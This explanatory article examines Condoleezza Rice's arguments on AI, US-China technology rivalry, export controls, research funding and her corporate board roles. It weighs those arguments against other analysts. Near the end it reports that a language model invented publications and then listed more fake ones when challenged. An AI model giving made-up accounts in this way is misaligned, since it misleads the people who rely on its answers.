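# Condoleezza Rice on artificial intelligence, geopolitics and US-China technology competition

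## Rice's career and the roles from which she speaks about technology

Condoleezza Rice (born 1954) is an American political scientist and former diplomat. She was National Security Advisor (2001–2005) and then Secretary of State (2005–2009) under President George W. Bush. Since September 2020 she has directed the Hoover Institution, a public policy research institute at Stanford University. She argues that a democracy, not China, must lead in artificial intelligence and other new fields, and that government, companies and universities must work together to achieve this.

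Rice's arguments use three terms repeatedly. "Frontier technologies" is her collective name for artificial intelligence, quantum computing, synthetic biology, robotics, space technology and similar fields. "Export controls" are government limits on selling goods to particular countries. For example, a maker of advanced chips may need a licence to ship them to a Chinese buyer, and the government can refuse it. "Decoupling" means deliberately separating the US and Chinese economies, above all in technology. It can extend to investment, supply chains and research ties as well as sales, so a government can restrict a few products without wanting to decouple.

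### From Soviet studies to the State Department

Rice worked on military and foreign policy before she turned to technology. She earned her doctorate at the University of Denver in 1981 with a dissertation on relations between the Communist Party and the military in Czechoslovakia, and joined Stanford's political science faculty that year as a specialist on the Soviet Union. In 1986 she went on a fellowship to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, where she worked on nuclear strategic planning. Brent Scowcroft, a former National Security Advisor, had noticed her at a meeting of arms control experts at Stanford. When he became National Security Advisor again in 1989, under President George H. W. Bush, he made her his Soviet expert on the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. She stayed until 1991, through German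 reunification and most of the Soviet collapse.

Back in California, she joined the boards of Transamerica, Hewlett-Packard and the oil company Chevron. Chevron was pursuing a $10 billion project in Kazakhstan. Rice knew the region and the country's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, and she travelled there for the company. She later brought the same knowledge of governments to the technology companies that recruited her.

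Rice was Stanford's provost, the university's chief academic and budget officer, from 1993 to 1999. She inherited a $20 million deficit, promised to balance the budget within two years, and then announced a surplus of more than $14.5 million. She brings experience managing a university's budget to her comments on universities as part of national strength.

Most audiences know Rice for her eight years in George W. Bush's administration. Her experience there included the crisis of April 2001, when an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. She returned to Stanford in March 2009 and added a professorship at its business school in 2010. Her profile page at Stanford's institute for human-centred artificial intelligence (HAI), *Condoleezza Rice*, lists her as a member of the institute's advisory council.

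Rice's expertise is in how rival states behave, how governments make decisions and what a university costs to run. She is not an engineer, so a reader can reasonably give her views on those subjects more weight than her views on what AI systems will be able to do.

### The Hoover Institution

Herbert Hoover, a Stanford graduate who later became US president, founded the Hoover Institution in 1919 as a library for documents on the First World War. It grew into a research institute in the middle of the century, and in 1959 Stanford's trustees made it an independent institution within the university. It is still officially a unit of Stanford, but it has its own board of overseers and supports itself with its own income. Its fellows do not need the approval of Stanford's tenure committees, though some also hold university posts.

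Private gifts supply nearly half of the Hoover Institution's funding, and its endowment supplies the rest. In 2025 it took in $111.4 million, spent $130 million and had an endowment of $921 million. It promotes free enterprise, personal liberty and limited government, and most observers call it conservative. It has supplied officials to Republican presidents for decades. In 1981, more than thirty current or former fellows worked for the Reagan administration.

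The Hoover Institution's directors dispute the charge that it is partisan. Rice answered that charge before Stanford's faculty senate in January 2021 with figures showing that Hoover fellows gave money equally to both parties. Those figures concern party loyalty, not the institution's stated preference for markets and small government, which is more relevant when Rice, as its director, discusses how far the state should steer technology.

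Directing the Hoover Institution gives Rice a staff, a publishing house and access to policymakers. Her technology work is also based there and includes the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a guide for policymakers that Hoover produces with Stanford's School of Engineering.

### C3.ai

Rice's closest tie to the AI industry was her seat on the board of the software company C3.ai, which she held for almost seventeen years. She joined in December 2009, according to InsiderTrades' *Condoleezza Rice net worth and biography*, less than a year after the founder, Thomas Siebel, became chairman. In August 2026, the board announced in C3.ai's *Proxy Statement* (2026) that she would not stand for re-election and that her term would end at the annual meeting on 26 October. It gave no reason. Lincoln (2026) reported in *C3.ai Shareholders Approve Directors, Pay, Auditor and Equity Plan at Annual Meeting*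 that shareholders elected other people to the three open seats.

C3.ai sells a platform on which large organisations build and run AI applications, and ready-made applications for tasks such as predicting machinery failures, detecting fraud and managing supply chains. It is small by the standards of the AI industry. It reported revenue of $52.4 million and a net loss of $92.8 million for the three months to the end of July 2026 in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator.

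C3 AI does sell to the military and to intelligence agencies, and these sales are central to its business. The 22 agreements it closed in that quarter included contracts with the Marine Corps, the Defense Logistics Agency and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), as well as with Ford and Johnson & Johnson. Two quarters earlier, it had announced new or larger agreements with the Navy, the Missile Defense Agency and the US intelligence community. Federal, defence and aerospace customers accounted for 55% of its bookings in that earlier quarter, and the value of those bookings had risen by 134% in a year. John Hyten, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joined the company's board in 2024.

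C3.ai paid its outside directors in stock options, not cash. These options are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and are worth using only if the market price rises above it. Rice's award for the year to April 2026 had an accounting value of $349,989, the same as that of several other outside directors. According to the *Proxy Statement*, her total interest in August 2026 was 594,156 shares, including 518,870 under options, the second-largest option holding listed for an outside director. This gave her a financial reason to want the company to do well, but her interest was less than 1% of the company and gave her very little power over it. Siebel controlled 48.9% of the votes.

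Leaving the board did not immediately end that interest. Under the company's current share plan, a departing director normally has three months to exercise vested options, which would give her until late January 2027. An individual agreement can set a different period, however, and the oldest awards fall under an earlier plan. She also held about 75,000 shares outright in August, and the plan does not require her to sell them.

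The board classed Rice as independent under New York Stock Exchange rules, meaning it found that she had no material relationship with the company beyond her board seat. The test does not cover whether a director would gain from a rise in the share price, and it concerns ties to the company more than ties between people. C3 AI's *Board of Directors*, an undated page on the company's website, describes Siebel as a director of the Hoover Institution, which Rice runs. This presumably means he had a seat on its governing board. If so, each for a time helped oversee an organisation that the other led. Siebel's biography in the 2026 filing omits the Hoover role, so he may have given it up. The Hoover Institution has also published a friendly conversation between the two, partly about learning to play the organ. None of this is improper, but it suggests that Rice is not a detached observer of the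 company.

### Dropbox and the protest of 2014

Dropbox sells online storage and file sharing to individuals and businesses. Its dealings with intelligence agencies became an issue in 2014 mainly because it held its customers' private files.

Rice joined Dropbox's board in April 2014, when the company was still private. Fortune's *What's next for Dropbox* (2014) called the move controversial, because Rice had "helped justify warrantless wiretapping by the NSA" and now held one of only four seats. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international calls and emails of people inside the United States without the court orders that the law normally required. Rice was National Security Advisor when the programme began and Secretary of State when the press exposed it in December 2005, and she defended it in public.

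Critics thought the timing made the appointment worse, because less than a year earlier Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had revealed how much data the agency was obtaining from American internet companies. Opponents set up a website called Drop Dropbox and urged customers to move their files elsewhere unless the company removed her. They argued that someone who had supported warrantless surveillance should not help govern a company that people trust with their documents. They also objected to her part in the Iraq war and the Bush administration's interrogation programme, and to her earlier seat on Chevron's board.

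Dropbox kept Rice, and Drew Houston, its co-founder and chief executive, replied on the company's blog within days. He wrote that her appointment would not change Dropbox's commitment to its users' privacy, and that the company wanted her knowledge of international affairs as it expanded abroad.

Houston's reply met only part of the objection. He had a fair answer to the fear that Rice would open customers' files to the government, because a director does not normally handle such files and a company can receive a legal demand for data whoever sits on its board. Many of the critics, however, were questioning her judgement. A board helps to decide how hard a company resists such demands, and Rice had publicly defended a programme that bypassed the courts. Houston promised continuity and did not discuss that record. The objection to her judgement was reasonable in 2014, and it remains relevant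 whenever she cites democratic values as a reason to prefer American technology. No evidence has come to light that she weakened privacy at Dropbox.

Despite the protest, Rice served on Dropbox's board for seven years, during which the company went public. In its *Form 8-K* (2021), Dropbox reported that she had told the board on 23 March 2021 that she would not stand for re-election because she wanted to focus on other commitments, including her new post at Hoover. Her term ended with that year's annual meeting. She remained on C3.ai's board for another five years.

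### The consulting firm and the question of disclosure

Rice is also a partner in Rice, Hadley, Gates & Manuel, which InsiderTrades describes as an international strategic consultancy. Stephen Hadley and Robert Gates served with her in the Bush administration, Hadley as her deputy and then her successor as National Security Advisor, and Gates as Secretary of Defense. Anja Manuel is a former State Department official. The firm sells advice on politics and markets abroad. It is the least visible of Rice's interests because a private partnership, unlike a listed company, has no general duty to publish its clients or its partners' earnings. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether it works for defence contractors or AI companies.

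Rice's C3.ai holdings are public because securities law requires the company to disclose them. The filings do not show whether she mentions the holdings to audiences when she talks about AI policy.

Rice's financial interests matter most when she argues that the US government should buy more from private technology firms or adopt AI faster, since C3.ai earns much of its money that way. They matter less when she discusses export controls, which mainly affect companies that make chips and chipmaking machines. They explain very little of what she says about the danger from a rival power. She was studying the armed forces of communist states almost thirty years before she joined an AI company, and someone with that training could easily reach her view of China without a financial stake.

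Rice's business roles have also taught her things most former diplomats don't know, such as how slowly government agencies buy software and what a young company needs to survive. Her seat on C3.ai's board gave her both this kind of knowledge and a financial stake, so it belongs next to her academic titles in any account of what she said about AI and government before 26 October 2026.

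## Why she says a democracy must win the technology race with China

Rice's fullest written case for winning the technology race is in *The Perils of Isolationism* (Rice, 2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay mainly about the danger of the United States withdrawing from world affairs. Only a few paragraphs of the essay are about technology.

Rice argues that China trades with the whole world and can compete in technology as well as in arms. She says new technologies will become the main source of national power. Because American restrictions can slow China's progress but cannot stop it, she believes the United States has to move faster. She thinks the leading country should be a democracy, where the press and legislature examine new technologies openly.

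### A rival unlike the Soviet Union

Rice, who advised the White House on the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended, rejects the comparison American politicians often make between that conflict and the rivalry with China. She thinks the present is more dangerous. The Soviet Union cut itself off from the world economy, while China began to open up in the late 1970s. By 2001, China's trade with the United States had reached $120 billion, about five times the level of a decade earlier.

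Supply chains grew around that trade. When the pandemic struck in 2020, American officials realised how much the United States depended on China for rare-earth minerals and ingredients for medicines. Chinese firms had also taken the lead in batteries. Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its own, made 90% of the world's advanced chips.

American leaders, including Rice, had hoped trade would loosen the Communist Party's hold on China. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, she still said integrating China was probably the right bet, because she saw no realistic way to isolate 1.4 billion people. She thought the mistake was letting integration go too far. She and her colleagues used to say that a country could not have both economic freedom and political control. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, apparently agreed and chose political control over economic freedom.

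Rice said in the same interview that the Soviet Union was a military giant but tiny in economic and technological terms. That description is too simple, because Soviet engineers launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. Her own essay likens the American reaction to China to the shock of that launch. Her contrast with China still holds in a narrower form, because the Soviet economy never turned such feats into good civilian computers or consumer goods.

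### Technology as the source of power

Rice wrote in her essay that "transformative technologies will be the most important source of national power", and she has explained elsewhere how a lead in AI or quantum computing turns into power. In the Hoover interview she pointed to China's policy of "civil-military fusion", which gives the armed forces access to civilian technology. She feared that American investment in Chinese firms had helped those forces to push the United States out of the Indo-Pacific. In an earlier talk, *Russia, China, and Great Power Conflict*, she said that China appeared to want the technological lead both to build its economy and to replace the United States as the leading power.

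As evidence of that aim, she cites Xi's declaration that China would surpass the United States in frontier technologies by 2035. In the essay she dated it to a 2017 speech, but at INSITE 2026, a conference for financial executives organised by the bank BNY, she dated it to 2015, according to the investment news site Funds Society.

Neither version closely matches the main Chinese documents of those years. The best match for 2017 is Xi's report to the Communist Party congress that October, which called for China to be among the world's leaders in innovation by 2035. It did not name the United States as the country to beat. The 2015 date fits Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that China's cabinet issued that May, but its target for 2035 was only a middle position among the leading manufacturing countries. A separate cabinet plan from July 2017 set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030.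 Rice is right that China's government wants to lead, and 2017 is the better date, but the vow to overtake the United States by 2035 seems to be her own paraphrase.

Other analysts accept that AI matters greatly but doubt that "race" is the right word. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, criticised the Trump administration's July 2025 AI action plan in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), also in Foreign Affairs, objecting to the idea of a contest with a single finish line and victor. In his view, the United States and China are following different paths.

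Kyle Chan and R. David Edelman described those paths in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), a podcast from Brookings, a Washington research institute. Chan said that American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while Chinese policymakers care more about using AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Edelman said that American officials often use the race to justify policies they already favour, although he thought belief in the race was more genuine in China.

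Rice's own statements partly answer this, because they leave room for several contests at once. She has not tied the race to AGI, and her "frontier technologies" include much more than AI. In a November 2025 Stanford Engineering podcast, *The future of emerging technologies*, she spoke of a separate "enabling race" for energy, research and trained scientists, and complained that Washington thinks only about AI.

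Her argument is weaker when she calls AI a two-horse race, as she did at BNY, because she does not say what would count as winning. She came closest in February 2025, when she told Fox News that the United States was the technological leader and "we have to keep it that way". If winning means staying ahead, the race never ends. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but it changes what the race can justify, because voters might accept some risks, such as lighter regulation, for a short time but not for decades.

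### Slowing China and outrunning it

Rice expects restrictions on China to work only temporarily. In the essay, she wrote that targeted sanctions might slow China's military and technological progress "at least for a while". In November 2025, she joked that people with her background love export controls, but said that against China they are "only good for a little while". She wanted the government to control what it must but not rely on controls for the future.

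Her example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong AI model in January 2025 even though the United States restricted sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China. She said the model astonished national security experts but not computer scientists. At BNY, she said this was because the scientists had been reading the company's papers.

She also reportedly told the BNY audience that none of DeepSeek's scientists had studied outside China, which is overstated. In a 2025 study for Hoover, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston found that more than half of the company's researchers had never left China to study or work, but about a quarter had spent time at American institutions. Rice's broader point that China can now train excellent AI researchers at home still holds.

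Some specialists give the controls more credit. David Feith, a former State Department official, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that computing power would probably decide the competition. Feith (2026) said that China's best AI chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits the controls with helping American firms to a seven-month lead. It warns that the Trump administration's decision to allow more chip exports could advance China's AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone. Chan, whose view is closer to Rice's, thinks the controls slow Chinese companies now but also give the Chinese government a strong reason to build a chip industry that needs nothing from abroad.

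American companies have far more AI hardware than Chinese ones. In testimony that Brookings published in April 2026, Chan said American companies were putting hundreds of thousands of AI chips into their data centres, while Chinese companies were short of computing power because of export controls and a lack of capital. He noted that the Chinese company Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

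The lead in the models themselves is harder to measure. Chan testified that American models were clearly ahead on a wide range of benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI can do. Edelman said in the Brookings podcast that estimates of the lead differ from person to person, and mentioned three, six and eighteen months.

The shorter estimates favour Rice because they imply that Chinese developers have stayed close with much less hardware, as one would expect if controls slow a determined rival without stopping it. Feith could still be right, since the gap might have closed entirely without the controls, and a company needs chips to serve its users as well as to train its models. Even eighteen months would be a short lead in a contest that Rice expects to decide national power.

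### Inventing a technology and spreading it

If the lead is that short, who uses AI well may matter more than who invents it. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, which appeared in the same issue of Foreign Affairs as Rice's essay, George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that spreading a technology through an economy matters more than inventing it. One case in his research is the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemistry but the United States rose faster by spreading new ways of making machines across many industries. The Soviet Union after Sputnik fits the same pattern.

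Rice's essay barely touches on this. She wrote about innovation and which country would be ahead. By November 2025 she was saying she wanted American technology and AI models all over the world. She compared AI with 5G, the mobile network standard. She said American pressure had helped keep the Chinese company Huawei out of close allies' networks, but much of the rest of the world bought its equipment.

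At BNY in 2026, she said that the United States led in the most advanced research, partly because of its chip controls, but that Chinese organisations were adopting AI faster. She also said that China's cheap open models, which anybody can download and run, were spreading around the world faster than American ones. She warned her audience against believing that everything China does is copying. This is the largest change in her argument since 2024, and it brings her much closer to Ding's view.

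Her concern about open models is well founded. Ryan Hass, who hosted the Brookings podcast, pointed out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba use open models to win customers worldwide. Leading American companies concentrate on the most advanced closed models, which stay on their owners' computers. Edelman said that some American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models, despite their discomfort, because these can cost 5% as much as American ones.

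The evidence on adoption is less clear. When Ding wrote, he believed China was worse at spreading technology than at inventing it. Edelman thinks the opposite is true of AI, with Chinese firms "wiring the factory floor" while Americans chase benchmark scores. Rice evidently agrees with Edelman, but the report of her BNY remarks gives no figures.

Rice talks mostly about selling technology abroad, while Ding's theory is mainly about using it well at home. She does want schools to use AI, and she urged BNY executives to make their existing staff more productive instead of replacing them. But she has not said how she would divide money between frontier research and help for ordinary schools and businesses.

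Rice could reply, though she has not, that being first still matters in defence and intelligence, where a few months' lead in finding weaknesses in an opponent's computers could be valuable. Edelman allows for some narrow but important national security uses. That would justify racing in a few fields, but it would not make invention the better investment everywhere.

### Restrictions short of full decoupling

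Rice does not want to cut economic ties with China. In the essay she opposed "blunt sanctions", which she thought would fail and cripple the American economy. She took a much harder line on Iran and on Russia, which she wanted to isolate. But she supported penalties for particular Chinese conduct. At an Atlantic Council event in September 2024, for example, she said that the United States should not let Chinese banks get away with supporting Russia's war effort.

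Her position on decoupling depends on the sector. She wrote that technological decoupling was "well underway" and presented it as an understandable response to Chinese behaviour. For most other goods and services, she thought trade and investment between the two countries still benefited the world economy. She also wanted China to keep a stake in the international system, for stability and because problems such as climate change are hard to solve without China.

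This restraint follows from the essay's main purpose, which is to oppose what she calls the new Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse: populism, nativism, isolationism and protectionism. Rice thinks these "tend to ride together" and could persuade Americans to withdraw from world affairs. She argues that China and Russia would then shape the world instead because, as she often puts it, "Great powers don't mind their own business".

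The technology race gives her a further reason to resist all four. The United States needs Taiwan's chips, foreign markets and talented immigrants. It also needs allies, and on PBS's *Firing Line* in October 2024 she urged them to combine their capabilities in fields such as cyber warfare and the new technologies. Populism is a threat partly because supporters of globalisation, herself included, neglected the miners and steelworkers who lost their jobs. She expects new technology to "severely punish those who cannot keep up", so she wants serious spending on education and training. This part of her case has little force for anyone who rejects American leadership of the world, as the Libertarian Institute's *Condoleezza Rice Won’t Learn* (2024) does.

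Her two aims conflict. Limits on Chinese technology shelter American companies from competition, even when the motive is security, and they encourage other governments to do the same. Rice noticed part of the problem in 2024, when she wrote that the rush to move production home or to friendly countries was a sign of weakening integration. She proposes keeping the restrictions narrow but offers no test for how far they should go. Because the same AI chip can serve a hospital, a car maker or an army, officials can describe almost any limit as targeted.

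### Why the winner's political system matters

Rice makes her case for democracies in general, not just the United States. She wrote in the essay that democracies will investigate new technologies, hold hearings about them in Congress and debate their effects in public, and that "authoritarians will not".

She has barely changed this part of her case. On Fox News in February 2025 she said that China would not have guardrails for AI and would hide its problems and lie about them, as it did with COVID-19. In November 2025 she accepted that mistakes would happen in the United States too, but said, "I would rather have those mistakes take place in a democracy". At BNY she argued that nobody can predict all the problems AI will cause, so an open society with investigative journalists should be the one to develop it. Her argument holds even if democracies make as many mistakes, provided they discover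 and correct them sooner.

The comparison with COVID-19 has a factual basis. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. Democratic governments also hide things, but they have much more trouble keeping them hidden. The US warrantless surveillance programme, which ran during Rice's time in government, stayed secret for about four years until journalists exposed it and Congress held hearings.

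Her claim that China will have no guardrails is wrong if taken literally. Since August 2023, China has had binding rules for companies that offer generative AI to the public. Those rules protect the Communist Party from criticism as well as users from harm, and Chinese journalists are not free to investigate how well the rules work. Rice would do better to say that outsiders cannot check China's guardrails.

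A more serious problem is that an American lead does not prevent Chinese mistakes. If Chinese developers are only months behind, they will soon build similar systems and may have the same failures, and their government can hide those failures whether China is first or second. Racing could also make both sides less careful. When President Trump agreed with Xi in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

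The best answer available to Rice, though she has not spelled it out, is that whoever leads the race often encounters a danger first. If an American company finds a serious flaw and makes it public, developers everywhere get a warning. This works only if the company discloses the flaw, because Congress and the press cannot examine what they do not know about.

Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the chip controls as Biden's commerce secretary, argued in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that the United States should outcompete China on the technology while working with it on the risks. Later the same month, she said in New Delhi that no country, company or industry could manage AI alone, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) reported. She added that she was not asking anyone to slow down. The two governments have begun to try something similar. Scott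 Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Rice's position allows for this. She told the Atlantic Council that she wanted to put a floor under relations with China, but said any improvement "has to start in Beijing", with an end to its aggressive behaviour towards its neighbours. She and Raimondo therefore disagree mainly about which side should move first. But if Chinese officials hide their failures, as Rice expects, they may not report them to Washington either. That is a good reason to begin with test methods, which American researchers can try out without trusting Chinese officials.

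## What she asks of government, companies and universities

Rice sees a role for companies, universities and the federal government in keeping the United States ahead. Companies turn research into products. Universities do basic research that may never make money and train the scientists everyone else hires. The federal government pays for the basic research and should regulate companies without stopping them from inventing.

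The arrangement dates from the end of the Second World War, when Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had run much of America's wartime science, proposed that the government pay universities to pursue the most promising ideas. At an event in the Senate in February 2025, Rice called this "absolutely brilliant" and said the government had earned its money back through new industries (Hoover Institution transcript, 2025).

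She accepts that the balance has since shifted towards companies. In the Stanford Engineering podcast of November 2025, she said that private firms lead in AI and probably in quantum computing, while universities struggle to match their salaries and computing power. She was content for the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centres, to keep their lead. In return, she wanted them to invest in university research and exchange staff with university laboratories. She also expected the government to ask more of these companies, and pointed to its recent investment in the chipmaker Intel as a new kind of US policy.

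### Federal money for research

Rice directs an institution that favours limited government, but she wants Washington to spend more on research. In February 2025 she told Fox News that the government should "keep and increase" its spending on frontier technologies at universities. She argues that companies will not pay for work with no foreseeable profit. On the podcast she described herself as a capitalist who did not want the profit motive to drive all research. Her example was neural networks, the type of program behind today's AI, which academics worked on for decades before computers became powerful enough to make them useful.

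By July 2025 the Trump administration was withholding research money from leading universities, partly to force changes in campus culture. Rice told Alex Kantrowitz of Big Technology that the country had no "Plan B" if it crushed university research.

She and her co-chairs support this argument with figures in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Foreword* (2026). Federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.66% in 2016. The United States still spends more than China on basic research, but China's spending is growing six times as fast and will overtake America's by the end of the decade if the trend since 2012 continues.

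Some of these figures make the case look stronger than it is. In 1964 the United States was paying for the race to the Moon, so almost any later year looks low by comparison, and the 2016 figure is ten years old. The co-chairs also write that in 2024 China first passed the United States in the Nature Index, a count of papers in leading science journals, but the article they cite appeared in May 2023. These problems don't invalidate the comparison of growth rates, which matters most for a race with China.

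American companies now spend far more on research than they did in the 1960s, but Rice and her co-chairs argue that this money can't replace federal grants because investors want returns too soon. Allison Okamura, a Stanford roboticist, said at the 2025 launch that her industry grants often last about a year, so she starts looking for the next one as soon as the money arrives. Rice's argument is a good one, but it also serves the interests of Stanford, which receives a great deal of federal research money and where she is a professor and former provost.

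### Foreign students and American schools

Rice wants the best foreign students, including those from China, to keep coming to the United States. In July 2025 she told Arun Majumdar, dean of Stanford's school of sustainability, that she wanted Chinese students in her classes and in his laboratories, the Hoover Institution reported. She thought this was good for both countries, and that free peoples benefit if more people experience freedom.

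That last reason resembles her old, failed hope that trade would loosen the Communist Party's hold on China. The practical reason is stronger. Herbert Lin, the physicist who edits the Stanford review, complained at the 2025 launch that the United States trains graduate students from around the world and then makes them leave after their doctorates, even though they want to stay.

The security risk is also real. Glenn Tiffert, a research fellow at Hoover, co-edited a report on Chinese science for a programme of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine. The report describes civilian laboratories in China passing advances in AI and robotics to the armed forces almost immediately, and it urges American researchers to be more careful about partnerships. Rice's wish and Tiffert's warning are compatible only if universities can decide project by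 project what is too sensitive to share, which is harder than admitting everybody or nobody.

Rice's greatest worry is American schooling, which foreign talent would not fix. On a panel that month, the Aspen Security Forum's *The Long View From Aspen* (2025), she stood by her earlier claim that the crisis in the country's schools was its biggest national security problem. She spoke of third graders who cannot read, graduates with large debts and useless degrees, and 37 federal training programmes, none of which she thought worked. She argued that people who see no chance for themselves will not support an active American role in the world.

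### Regulation and government buying

Rice said on the podcast that she was "in the light touch on the regulation side". She had been slightly more specific in February 2025, after Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at a summit in Paris. She praised Vance and said some of Europe's attempts to restrain American companies were troubling. She also said regulation would come but should not stop innovation.

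A light touch could mean anything from no rules to a few well-chosen ones, and Rice has not said which rules for AI companies she would accept. Her own reasoning supports at least one, such as a duty to report serious failures or to let outsiders test the most powerful models. Either would cost a large company little and would give Congress and the press the information that her case for democracies depends on.

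She has said less about how the government buys technology, though any plan to use AI in defence involves it. Robert Gates, the former defence secretary and her partner in the consulting firm, sat beside her on the Aspen panel and criticised both the Pentagon and Congress in more detail. He said that the Defense Department had not had a budget on time in fifteen years, and that it cannot start new programmes while it relies on stopgap funding. He also mocked Congress for adding about a thousand pages of advice on purchasing every year. He wanted contracts that run for five or ten years, because no shipbuilder will open a yard with only one year of funding.

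Rice told a story about bureaucracy at the State Department, where ten people once had to approve a birthday message to the president of Bulgaria. At the end she said she completely agreed with her fellow panellists, one of whom had just called for a thorough overhaul of government. In these remarks she expressed sympathy for reform more than a plan for it.

### Advice for companies

Rice's main work on companies is *Political Risk* (2018), written with Amy Zegart, a Stanford political scientist who studies intelligence agencies. It grew out of a course they taught to business students. They define political risk as the probability that a political action will significantly affect a company's business. The action need not come from a government. In one of their examples, a low-budget documentary about a captive killer whale drove visitors away from SeaWorld's theme parks.

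They count ten types of risk: wars, civil unrest, new laws, broken contracts, corruption, terrorism, sanctions and similar laws that reach across borders, the use of natural resources as a political weapon, social activism, and cyber threats.

Their method has four steps: understand, analyse, mitigate and respond. The 2014 attack on the film studio Sony Pictures shows how they fit together. Sony was preparing to release *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. In June, North Korea's government called the film an act of war. In November, hackers wiped thousands of the studio's computers and published unreleased films, private emails, salaries and employees' Social Security numbers. The FBI blamed North Korea.

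- **Understand.** A company decides how much political risk it will accept and looks for its blind spots. A studio that judges a comedy only by its likely audience has a large one.
- **Analyse.** Managers gather good information and use it in business decisions. Here the question was what an angry North Korea could do to a film company. Hackers linked to the country had already attacked South Korean banks and broadcasters in 2013.
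- **Mitigate.** The company reduces its exposure and plans how to limit the damage. Sony could not control North Korea, but it could have kept less sensitive material where one intruder could reach it all.
- **Respond.** The company handles the crisis and learns from it. When the hackers threatened cinemas, the big chains withdrew and Sony cancelled the Christmas release. Within days it changed course and released the film online and in independent cinemas.

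All this is easier to see afterwards. Many governments issue threats, and a manager cannot use the four steps to work out how much to spend on one that will probably not be carried out. The steps are mainly useful for getting somebody to ask the question before the release date. In October 2026 Rice gave similar advice about preparing for an AI event.

A larger limit, for AI, is that Rice and Zegart advise companies on protecting themselves, and treat new regulation as another business risk. A company that builds powerful AI can also be the source of the danger, and a method for protecting its profits will not necessarily protect anyone else.

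Rice and Zegart are finishing a second book, Zegart told Colin Kahl in an interview (Morgan 2026, *How Frontier Technology Is Rewriting the Rules of Power*). The first third explains why the international order of the past eighty years has broken down. That order rested on shared trade rules, American economic policies that helped other countries grow, and American military protection, and they think none of these will return in the old form. The rest of the book shows businesses how to use methods from national security.

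### The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

Rice's advice to government comes mostly through the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR). At the first Washington launch, in January 2024, which the Hoover Institution transcribed, Zegart traced the review to a visit that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, made to Stanford in about 2022. He asked how the university was thinking about emerging technology. The original co-chairs were Rice, Zegart, the dean of engineering Jennifer Widom and the economist John Taylor, who is no longer a co-chair. HAI, Stanford's AI institute, is now a partner alongside Hoover and the engineering school.

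Rice and Widom recruited scientists by holding open lunches for anyone who wanted policymakers to understand their work. Tenured professors lead the review of each field and present it at seminars, where colleagues from other fields and members of an advisory board question them. Postdoctoral researchers and students interview faculty and draft background material. Each chapter explains the basics, recent advances, what may come next and the main policy questions. More than a hundred scholars now take part in the wider project.

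The 2026 edition covers AI, biotechnology, cryptography, energy, materials science, neuroscience, quantum technologies, robotics, semiconductors and space. Eight fields have had chapters in all three editions. The 2023 edition also had a chapter on nuclear technologies, and the 2025 edition had one on lasers. In 2026 the editors moved lasers into a chapter on themes that cut across fields. They also gave quantum technologies a separate chapter, after covering them in the semiconductor chapter in earlier editions.

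The editors also expanded that chapter of common themes, partly to warn against "frontier bias", the assumption that only the most advanced technology can change the world. They cite DeepSeek as an example. The warning is useful for Rice too, since so much of her case rests on staying at the frontier.

A senator from each party has helped present each edition of the review in Washington. Warner appeared in January 2024 with Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. Young returned in 2025 with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. The Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Dave McCormick took part in January 2026, when Rice stressed that the review "is not about policy recommendations", the Hoover Institution (2026) reported. She and her co-chairs think Washington already has too many reports full of forgotten proposals. Their foreword nonetheless argues plainly for more federal research money.

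Warner had once asked several government agencies which technologies mattered most, and each gave him a different list. In 2024, he said he liked SETR's list of ten but wondered whether any list would lead a slow-moving government to overlook an important technology that wasn't on it.

### What the 2026 edition covers on AI

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was the faculty adviser for the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's AI chapter, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The chapter dates from September 2025, and some parts of its account of AI capability have held up better than others. According to the chapter, language models could already beat the median human score on law school and medical exams. Its caution that a good score does not prove mastery of the underlying skill is still sound.

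The pages on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are out of date. In 2025 agents often forgot details, drifted from their goals or got stuck repeating the same step. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The chapter is better on risk because it gives examples. When a Stanford professor asked a model for ten of her publications, it listed five real ones and five fake ones. When she objected, it listed two more fake ones. In one study, programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. Altering a picture of a stop sign in ways a person can't see can make an AI system read it as a yield sign. Researchers know about these faults, but a fix for one case often fails in the next.

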